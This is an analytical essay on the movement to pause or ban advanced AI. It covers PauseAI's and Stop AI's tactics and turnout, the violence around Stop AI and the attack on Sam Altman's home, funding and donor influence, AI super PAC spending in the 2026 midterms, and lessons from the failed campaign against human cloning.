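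It is debatable whether a prohibition campaign tries to displace its opponents. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind in business and forbid a product neither has finished, but it would also stop them from pursuing a goal they treat as central. The protest group Stop AI also demands a permanent ban on human-level AI, which comes closer to displacement. Gamson's results give campaigners a reason to prefer the narrower demand.

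### What people do between protests

Suzanne Staggenborg found in her 1988 study of the American abortion-rights movement that volunteers started most of the organizations and invented most of the tactics. Paid professionals kept the organizations going when public interest fell, and they did much of the coalition work, partly because they could attend meetings during the day. But organizations with professional staff and formal procedures preferred lobbying to disruption.

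PauseAI is a federation with little central control. Da Rui and Fournes report an organized presence in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and a first campaign coordinated across 12 national groups. The international organization helps start new chapters, which then become separate legal bodies. PauseAI US is fully independent and has its own leadership.

The British chapter has achieved a fair amount with very few people. In early 2026 it had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who reliably turned up when asked. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. That December it sent every member of Parliament a memo before a debate on AI safety, and by its own account three of them drew on its notes in their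 speeches. One of the three, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled the chapter's proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A film screening in Parliament went less well, drawing two members of the Commons and one of the Lords. The chapter reached the second level of success, access to decision-makers, without needing a large crowd.

Humans in Control, an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, puts nearly all its effort into the work between protests. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. Organizers call this structure a snowflake. One employee who supports ten leaders with ten volunteers each can keep a hundred people active, but if three of the leaders quit, thirty people may lose contact with the group. In August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director. The group is building chapters in states that vote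 early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who are still forming their views on AI. It wants the next president to act on AI safeguards early in 2029.

That plan makes sense only if the volunteers are still involved in 2028. Humans in Control says it is too early to know whether they will stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that run without close direction from staff. Those are better measures of progress than attendance at presentations. The group asked volunteers across the country to give a talk on AI risks for its day of action on November 14, 2026, and it would be useful to count how many of them organize something else afterwards.

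Earlier movements lost their activists quickly. In 1977, police arrested 1,414 people occupying the Seabrook nuclear site in New Hampshire. Moyer (1987), an American activist and trainer, writes in *The Movement Action Plan* that the arrests made nuclear power a national issue and that hundreds of new local groups formed within months. By the following February, the occupation's organizers were exhausted and convinced they had failed because construction was continuing. Some were talking about violent guerrilla action. Moyer argues that most activists reach this point within two years of a movement's breakthrough, even when the movement is doing well. He calls people who can start movements but not sustain them "take-off junkies".

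This theory is weak, partly because Moyer wrote the first version overnight to encourage the Seabrook organizers. Activists in a failing movement will also think it is failing, so their despair doesn't show whether the movement is failing or succeeding. At Seabrook, one reactor began operating in 1990 and the company never finished the other. Moyer's practical advice is still useful, though. He thinks national movements are only as strong as their local groups, and that local activists leave when they can't see how their work affects national policy.

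In later work, Moyer distinguished four roles that a movement needs. Citizens show that the cause fits ordinary values. Rebels force the issue into public view through protest and defiance. Change agents organize and educate the wider public, and reformers turn its support into laws. Da Rui and Fournes assign the reformer role to policy groups such as ControlAI and MIRI, and the citizen role to people such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and popular science communicators. They class PauseAI as a change agent because its protests show how many people care and do not defy authority, although most people would consider a group known for its marches a rebel. The distinction is convenient for them, but PauseAI does forbid its members to break the law, which supports it.

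### What a crowd tells a politician

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters try to display four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Sober clothes or the presence of clergy suggest worthiness, and matching banners suggest unity. Numbers can mean signatures as well as marchers. People show commitment by enduring anything from rain to prison. The four work together, since a politician has little to act on if a huge crowd can't agree on a demand or if a united group has only six members.

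Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested the idea on elected politicians in Belgium in an experiment published in 2017. They showed the politicians television news reports of a demonstration, altered to vary each of the four qualities. The reports changed how important the politicians considered the issue, what position they took and what they intended to do. Numbers and unity had the most influence. However, the politicians only stated their intentions and did not have to act on them. Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, a summary of research for animal advocates, still lists unity and commitment among the factors with limited evidence.

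The AI hunger strikes of 2025 showed commitment but involved few people. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went 30 days without food outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi held a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Morgan (2026), reporting on Stop AI for UnHerd, found that the strikes got press coverage but no response from either company.

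PauseAI made the London march of February 28, 2026, larger but somewhat less unified by organizing it with Pull the Plug, a new British group concerned mainly with the harms of existing AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators who objected to AI companies using their work, people worried about data centers' water use, and a speaker who hardly mentioned AI. The official demand was that AI companies' chief executives publicly support a pause, which someone watching the march probably could not have guessed.

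Estimates of the turnout differ. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 people in its press release. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and cited Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly after the march. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group remembers marching with "thousands". The lower figures are more credible because PauseAI had a strong incentive to report thousands if it had seen them.

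| Protest | Organizers | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2023 | PauseAI UK | 2 |
| London, summer 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| London, February 28, 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day, or "thousands" |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| London, November 21, 2026 | PauseAI UK | About 1,000 |
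| London, December 5, 2026 | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The November march went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* puts turnout at about a thousand people, most of them young. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same figure and reports that PauseAI called the march its largest rally. There seems to be no other count, so the figure may well come from the organizers.

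Two months earlier, tens of thousands of people had joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most one in twenty of the new supporters marched in November, even if every marcher was a new supporter. That isn't unusual for people who sign up online, but it means the chapter had far more names than volunteers to phone them.

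### The seven-month doubling

Early in 2026, PauseAI UK reported that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. Joseph Miller, its director, has said that the exact figure shouldn't be taken seriously and that the point is the accelerating growth. The November march is a chance to check the claim against a protest that came after it. Doubling time is

months elapsed ÷ log₂(later attendance ÷ earlier attendance),

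and 8.7 months separated the two London marches. At the claimed rate, 300 people in February would have become about 710 in November. The actual figure was higher, but the February count matters enormously. PauseAI UK considers that it and Pull the Plug supplied equal shares of that crowd, so one could also start from 150.

| Attendance assumed for February | Doubling time up to November | Implied march in November 2028 |
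|---|---|---|
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 3.2 months | About 180,000 |
| 300 (peak) | 5.0 months | About 27,000 |
| 500 (whole day) | 8.7 months | About 6,700 |
| PauseAI UK's reported rate | 7 months | About 11,000 |

If the volunteer who remembered "thousands" was right, the movement shrank. Even forecasts based only on the credible counts differ by a factor of 27 two years ahead, so the trend is useless for planning.

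If attendance kept doubling every seven months, PauseAI UK would draw a million people in September 2032 and the entire population of Britain in spring 2036. Growth has to slow well before then, but the figures don't show when. They also partly reflect how hard the organizers worked. A protest in February 2025 was unusually small because Miller was busy and spent less time on it. This is better evidence for hiring staff than for an exponential law, though one small protest is weak evidence for either.

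PauseAI UK does not expect to reach a million by steady growth alone. It hopes that if an AI disaster frightens millions of people, it will already have the volunteers and contacts to bring them onto the streets. The size of such a march would depend mostly on the disaster.

### Why 3.5% is the wrong target

Many activists have in mind a figure of 3.5% of a country's population. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth observed that campaigns in which that share took part at their peak had always succeeded. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 times the turnout at the November march.

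The figure comes from Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's data on campaigns to bring down governments, expel occupiers or win independence between 1900 and 2006. Waging Nonviolence points out that Chenoweth regards it as a description of the past rather than a prediction, and that researchers have found at least two exceptions. Chenoweth and Stephan also found that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as likely to succeed as violent ones, which fewer people dispute.

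Huge crowds can topple a government because the government depends on them. When soldiers refuse to shoot at their neighbors and civil servants stay at home, the ruler loses the means to rule. But ministers can ignore a march for a new law and keep governing, provided they expect to survive the next election. On February 15, 2003, up to two million people, about 3.4% of Britain's population, marched in London against invading Iraq, by the organizers' count. Britain joined the invasion the following month.

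Applying the rule to AI is harder still, because the people who could stop the work by withdrawing their cooperation are mostly a few thousand researchers, chipmakers and investors. A crowd in London includes few of them, and its members can't vote in American elections. Reaching the threshold also isn't necessary for a ban, since the landmine campaign won its treaty without bringing anywhere near 3.5% of any country's population onto the streets.

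### Radical groups and their moderate neighbors

A militant group can help or hurt moderates who share its cause, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines looked for this effect in the income of American civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. Outside donations to moderate groups such as the National Urban League rose steeply as Black Power groups gained attention and riots spread in the late 1960s. Haines concluded that white donors, including foundations and corporations, were backing moderates as an alternative to militants. The timing fits his conclusion, but the moderates had also just helped win major civil rights laws, and that success may also have attracted donations.

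In two experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effects of radical tactics and radical agendas separately. The 2,772 participants read about a movement with a moderate faction and a more radical one. The researchers kept the description of the moderates the same, but varied whether the other faction had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical tactics increased support for the moderates, whom participants saw as less extreme by comparison and found easier to identify with. A radical agenda alone had no such effect. This result suggests that Stop AI's more sweeping demand does not increase support for PauseAI, but that radical tactics such as blocking a doorway might.

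The researchers told participants clearly which faction had done what, but most newspaper readers don't get that help. A reader who sees that "AI activists" have attacked somebody may not know that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organizations, so nobody can count on the public blaming only the group responsible. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, anti-racist protesters seemed less reasonable and lost support when they used violence. Support in a survey also doesn't necessarily lead to votes in Congress.

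Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives a British example in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation, and the public disliked it. The group considered its protests a failure, but Rogers's organization credits them with raising the profile of insulation, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Rogers warns that protesters who turn to violence can harm the whole movement by making it look tainted.

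In Gamson's data, groups that used violence won more often than average, and *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?*, a review essay, notes that other early research found the same. But only a handful of Gamson's groups used violence. Gamson thought they did so because they were already strong and their targets were unpopular, so the violence was more likely a symptom of success than its cause. A movement whose largest gatherings draw a thousand people is not in that position. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock later found that armed groups fighting alongside nonviolent campaigns did not, on average, help those campaigns and tended to reduce participation in them.

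### Stop AI and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Stop AI began as a split from PauseAI over tactics. Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and in 2024 the two turned to civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI blocked entrances at OpenAI and chained doors shut. PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking kept its own record clean, but it also left the people most willing to take risks in a smaller organization, with fewer moderates to argue with them.

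The smaller organization then had its own splits. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. That autumn the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction and more about harms such as job losses. Morgan reports that Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November, came back to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Hall several times in the head when he didn't get it. According to Hall, Kirchner said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled Kirchner. When he disappeared, a member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. He was still missing three months later.

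Stop AI acted quickly once it saw a danger and called the police about Kirchner, one of its founders, which can't have been easy. It published what had happened and restated its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and denied any affiliation with him. Afterwards, members of Extinction Rebellion began mentoring Stop AI on how to look after its activists. Friends described Kirchner as under great stress and consumed by the fear that AI would hurt his sister. A movement that tells people everyone they love may soon die should expect some of them to take it very hard, and local organizers are best placed to notice.

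On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

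People who work on AI safety mostly condemned the attack too, while many strangers on Reddit and Instagram celebrated it. Transformer attributes the attack to campaigners raising the alarm before they had built a broad movement that could turn fear and anger into political work. That may be right, and the article points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. But we can't establish the cause from one suspect, and this one had already found a group that offered peaceful things to do.

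An organization can expel a member, but it has much less control over someone who only posts on its server. Freeman (1979), in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations*, notes that most movements have no hierarchy able to direct them. PauseAI can moderate its forums, train chapter leaders to report threats and refuse certain partners. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. The Center for AI Safety applied a similar standard to its own staff in 2025. It parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want the labs shut.

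## Who pays, and what the money does to a campaign

Training organizers and moderating forums take time, and few volunteers can give enough of it for years without pay. PauseAI has had little money for staff. Da Rui and Fournes report that it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year. In mid-2026 they warned that its money would run out in October.

### What a budget buys

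Da Rui and Fournes also published what PauseAI could do at different levels of funding. On $300,000 a year, it could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. About $1 million would add an operations director, two regional organizers, a policy director and a fundraiser. With about $3.5 million, it would hire staff to lobby in places such as Britain and the European Union and pay for its first advertising campaigns. An older plan on PauseAI's website gave priority to a social media director and a video creator. The new order makes more sense, because about 200 people a month already apply to volunteer, faster than the federation can take them in, and more advertising would mainly add to the number waiting.

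It is harder to fund a group's survival between crises. If a group has only one funder, and that funder has an 80% chance of renewing each year, the chance of five renewals in a row is 33% (0.8^5). If 1,000 members pay dues and each has the same chance of renewing, the group will lose about 200 of them a year, almost certainly between 170 and 230, and can plan to replace them. This calculation slightly overstates how steady dues are, because members tend to lose interest at the same time.

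PauseAI's French chapter is the only one that supports itself so far. It has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, but a hundred members paying €100 a year each would bring in only €10,000, so most of the money for the payroll probably comes from other sources. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, according to Miller, and the international organization had promised to cover that only until the end of June 2026. If 20,000 people joined the chapter's campaign in September and one in twenty of them gave £5 a month, they would cover £60,000 of the annual cost.

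It isn't clear how PauseAI has paid its bills since October. The organization was still operating on November 21, nearly five months after its promised funding ended, when its British chapter brought about a thousand people to Downing Street.

### How donors shape a campaign

Members who pay dues can stop paying, which gives them some control over their leaders. Relying on dues also makes a campaign's demand harder to change, because people who joined to win a pause may not pay for anything else. Small gifts from the wider public tend to rise and fall with the news, so a group that depends on them does best when its supporters are frightened. That gives it an incentive to frighten people, which is uncomfortable in a movement where some are already very distressed about the danger.

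A wealthy individual can give quickly and ask for little paperwork. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million. The institute can therefore run campaigns and fund other groups without raising money from the people who sign its statements, but those people also have no leverage over what it does.

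Government money can disappear after an election. Norway helped pay for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in its early years, then cut its support after a change of government in 2013.

American tax law makes it awkward for foundations to pay for a prohibition campaign's main task, getting a law passed. Charities may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support candidates, and a private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying. Even a foundation that wants a ban will find it easier to pay for research, public education or lawsuits.

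### The dispute over patronage

Sociologists have argued for decades over whether foundations sustain movements or tame them, and much of the evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. In "Channeling Black Insurgency" (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared the foundation grants the movement received between 1953 and 1980 with the record of protest. Grants mostly rose after protest did, and they kept rising into the early 1970s, after protest had declined. Most of the money went to moderate groups and to organizations with professional staff, such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

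Jenkins and Eckert concluded that grants channeled activism into professional organizations, which helped to protect legal gains but may have weakened local organizing. In their view, donors neither created the movement nor simply bought it off. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's civil rights grants of the late 1960s similarly favored established organizations in education and law.

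Donors can't have caused protests that began before they gave. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, an essay critical of foundations, quotes a later study in which Jenkins and Abigail Halcli called foundation support "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism". But the essay also describes grants that came before the mass protests. In 1953, two foundations began funding voter education through Highlander, a training center for activists in Tennessee. Rosa Parks attended a workshop there in the summer of 1955, a few months before her arrest set off the Montgomery bus boycott. A small early grant may have mattered a good deal, although Parks had already been active in the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization, for more than a decade.

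The civil rights movement also had resources that no foundation controlled. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) describes how Martin Luther King's organization worked through Black ministers who were willing to take part and recruit their parishioners. Those congregations could continue their work if a donor withdrew.

*The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis 2019) examines an earlier case in which a donor seems to have changed a campaign's goal. The NAACP's first priority in the 1910s and early 1920s was to stop lynching and mob violence. By 1925 it was severely short of money and had no prospect of a large donor for that work. The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, then tied the biggest donation the NAACP had ever received to work on education. The fund at first proposed $100,000, later reduced the sum, and had more power than the NAACP on the joint committee that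 oversaw the spending. Francis counted how often board minutes from 1911 to 1940 mentioned violence, education, labor and voting, and concluded that the fund had redirected the NAACP from violence to education, which Francis calls "movement capture".

The evidence for this is not conclusive. The NAACP kept lobbying for a federal anti-lynching law through the 1930s, and Southern senators blocked it, so defeat in Congress may also have made education lawsuits look more promising. A donor can also override a movement's priorities and still fund work that succeeds. The education lawsuits led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, which many people would count as the NAACP's greatest victory.

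Francis expects funders to have the most influence when an organization is young, when donors are scarce, or when its finances are unstable. All three were true of PauseAI in 2026. If a foundation had offered it $1 million that summer to campaign for better safety testing instead of a pause, PauseAI would have found it very hard to refuse. The Forge, a publication for organizers, argues that funders should supply money and leave strategy to the groups, because only the people carrying out a plan know enough to make good decisions about it. This is usually right about tactics but less convincing about what to demand, since a donor who follows politics in several countries may see problems that a small group in one of them misses.

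### How nuclear disarmament lost its largest donor

Foundations spent little on preventing nuclear war until the freeze campaign of the early 1980s made it a popular cause. A survey published in 1985 put their grants for peace and security at roughly $16 million in 1982 and $52 million in 1984. The MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation became important donors. As in the civil rights movement, the money came after the protests, and much of it went to universities and policy institutes rather than to the protest organizers.

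In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, to form what is now called Peace Action. Public interest fell sharply as the Cold War ended, and the combined organization shrank. The W. Alton Jones Foundation broke up in 2001, which removed another major source of grants.

MacArthur stayed much longer. Between 2014 and 2020 it made 231 nuclear grants worth more than $100 million, or over $14 million a year, and supplied more than half the annual budget of some programs. It decided to leave after outside evaluators saw no clear route to its main goal of reducing the world's stocks of material for nuclear weapons. It made about $30 million in final grants and wound the program down by 2023. Large recipients such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative had other donors, but university programs and small policy groups that had relied on MacArthur had to find new ones or do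 less. No foundation of its size immediately replaced it.

The timing was terrible, because Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats while MacArthur was winding down its nuclear grantmaking. MacArthur's reasoning was defensible, since a foundation that can't see how its grants will achieve their goal should consider spending the money elsewhere. But any campaign for a worldwide ban will look hopeless most of the time, so it needs some donors who will pay for readiness rather than visible progress.

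### What AI safety donors pay for

The largest donor to AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In October 2026 it gave a general support grant of $22.7 million to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That grant was about 38 times what PauseAI had spent since it was founded. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have made a comparable grant to any group campaigning for a pause or a ban.

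One of its founders and main donors, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which gives critics a reason to suspect a conflict of interest. But foundations with no stake in AI are also reluctant to fund movements. Devex's *Should philanthropic organizations partner with social movements* reports that only 10% of American grantmakers' money went to advocacy in 2021, and that less than 1% in Europe went to grassroots work and movement-building. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors leery of supporting grassroots organizing need to rethink* adds that this is partly because many foundations fund only formally registered nonprofits. PauseAI turns chapters into separate legal bodies, which should help with that.

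The Future of Life Institute funds pause advocates. Its *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant in May for public outreach based on the idea that nobody should build powerful AI before learning how to make it safe. That idea closely matches the first condition in the institute's own superintelligence statement, so this grant shows no sign of a donor pulling a group away from its goal.

ControlAI, which lobbies politicians for an international ban on superintelligence, estimates that it would need $50 million a year to significantly improve the odds of a ban within a few years (*ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development*). That is 250 times PauseAI's average annual spending, but less than either of the two largest AI networks in American politics raised for the 2026 elections.

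### The Bores race

Those networks work mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

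Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards but not a ban. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections. A prohibition campaign can't count on this network for funding, since some of the network's money comes from Anthropic, which would have to stop its most advanced work under a ban.

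The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. He had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second. Sledge puts their combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42% of what the two networks spent on that year's primaries.

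The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for the industry. The attack may even have helped the other side raise money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the group's $80 million arrived in the ten days before June 30, a period that included the primary. Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending. If they were right, the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent helped its opponents raise more than twice that amount. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has reason to say so, but Leading the Future did become much more cautious afterwards. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe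 seats.

| Money | Amount | Multiple of PauseAI's $600,000 since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI US | $200,000 | 0.3 |
| Guardrails Alliance against Laurie Buckhout | $612,000 | 1 |
| Leading the Future against Bores | $8.1 million | 14 |
| Public First for Bores | About $15 million | 25 |
| Coefficient Giving's October grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million | 38 |
| ControlAI's desired budget for one year | $50 million | 83 |
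| Public First Action, raised by June 30, 2026 | $80 million | 133 |
| Leading the Future at its start | About $100 million | 167 |

The industry's side declared less spending for or against candidates than its opponents did. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from super PACs that favor light regulation and $44.4 million from those that favor safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. But Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, so it must have used around $50 million in ways these figures don't cover. Bot Mutiny, summarizing Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Until somebody traces that money, nobody can say with confidence which side spent more on politics.

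### Why spending doesn't buy votes

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters who dislike an industry can hold its support against a candidate, so some of the spending may have helped Andrews.

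Public First also had mixed results. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in an Alabama Republican primary, but he then lost the general election. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican. Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had backed in her primary, also lost.

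Gage found that all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets lost, as did all six opposed by Tomorrow Together, another committee critical of the industry. The races weren't independent, so eleven losses were more likely than the 1 in 2,048 chance that separate coin tosses would give. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes a Democratic landslide that could bring the party 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Many Republicans in close races would have lost without any advertisements about AI.

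Committees can also improve their records by choosing easy races. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI networks, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half the PAC's money went to losing campaigns.

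Most voters also had other concerns. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Even more said the same about corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

Experiments suggest that campaigns on other issues have the same problem. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. That may be one reason the AI networks concentrated on primaries. But in Bores's primary, Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and still lost.

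Money can still influence a legislator who never faces an attack, because the threat of one may be enough. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that its losses have weakened that fear. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, whose remaining $20 million is a threat only to members of Congress who believe it could unseat them.

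## Alliances between groups with different reasons

A campaign that can't outspend an industry can still reach more people by allying with existing groups. Unions, churches and environmental groups already have mailing lists, meeting halls and lobbyists, and a senator who ignores a letter from AI researchers may well take a call from a teachers' union. But each partner has its own reason for joining, so it may want a different law. Together the partners can ask only for laws that all of them accept, so each new partner may leave them with fewer options.

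The campaign against human cloning is a good test of how much this matters, because nearly everyone involved agreed on the core demand.

### The campaign against human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88% of Americans called human cloning morally wrong. The National Academy of Sciences recommended a legal ban on cloning to produce babies in January 2002, mainly for safety reasons. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals of other species had died young or deformed.

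The fight was over cloning human embryos for research. Scientists hoped to clone a patient's cells, grow the resulting embryo in a dish for a few days and extract stem cells that the patient's body would not reject. Groups such as the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation supported this research. Religious conservatives opposed it as killing because they regarded the embryo as a human life.

Some feminists and environmentalists opposed embryo cloning for other reasons. Judy Norsigian, who supported abortion rights and co-wrote the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, told Congress that laboratories would need many eggs and that women would bear the medical risks of supplying them. Friends of the Earth worried that cloned embryos would make it easier to engineer children. These groups generally wanted a moratorium, while the conservatives wanted a permanent ban.

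The conservatives' bill, from Representatives Dave Weldon and Bart Stupak, forbade both uses and threatened offenders with up to ten years in prison. It passed the House twice. Sam Brownback and Mary Landrieu introduced a Senate version. Senators Dianne Feinstein, Edward Kennedy, Arlen Specter and Orrin Hatch had a rival bill that banned only cloned births. Hatch opposed abortion but didn't consider an embryo in a dish equivalent to one in a womb. Neither bill had the 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither came to a final vote.

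| Date | Where | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Senate | End debate on an early bill against cloning embryos | Failed, 42–54 |
| July 2001 | House | Ban cloned births only | Failed, 178–249 |
| July 2001 | House | Ban all human cloning | Passed, 265–162 |
| February 2003 | House | Ban cloned births only | Failed, 174–231 |
| February 2003 | House | Ban all human cloning | Passed, 241–155 |
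| November 2003 | UN Legal Committee | Postpone talks on a treaty | Passed, 80–79 |
| March 2005 | UN General Assembly | Non-binding declaration against all human cloning | Passed, 84–34 |
| June 2007 | House | Ban cloned births only | Failed, 204–213 |

Even a cloning scare did not break the deadlock. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced that it had produced a cloned baby. It never offered proof. Two months later, the total ban won 61% of the House vote, compared with 62% in 2001, and the Senate still did not act.

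In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty that would cover only cloned babies, so that governments could settle the easy question first and argue about embryos later. The United States, Costa Rica and the Vatican insisted that it cover embryos too. JURIST's *UN backs US-supported ban on human cloning* (2005) reports that the US government worked with anti-abortion groups and found support mostly in Roman Catholic countries. After four years, the only result was a declaration with no legal force. It calls on governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so a government that considers embryo research compatible with both can still allow it.

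The two camps described this result differently. *General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning*, published by C-Fam, an anti-abortion group that lobbies at the UN, calls it a "historic pro-life victory" and quotes Costa Rica's ambassador on its majority support. The 84 governments in favor were 71% of those voting yes or no, but only 44% of the UN's 191 members. Opponents had already argued that so many votes against and abstentions deprived the text of weight, according to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005). Britain went on licensing embryo research, which supported the opponents' view.

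### Why agreement on the core was not enough

Nearly all the legislators would have agreed that nobody should clone a baby. They disagreed about whether a law banning only that was better than no law. Many abortion opponents thought such a law was worse, because researchers could legally create cloned embryos as long as they later destroyed them. They called this "clone and kill". They also argued that once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, no inspector could stop a doctor from implanting one. Supporters of the research preferred no law to a law that would jail scientists.

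| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of embryo research | Ban all cloning | No law | Ban births only |
| Supporters of embryo research | Ban births only | No law | Ban all cloning |

Suppose that 45 senators hold each of these views and the other ten would vote for either bill. Each bill then gets 55 votes, five short of the 60 needed, so no law passes, though that was nobody's first choice. If the opponents of embryo research had swapped their second and last choices, a ban on cloned births would have passed with all 100 votes. The House vote of 2007 suggests that they ranked the options as the table shows, because most of the members who opposed embryo research voted against a bill that banned only cloned births.

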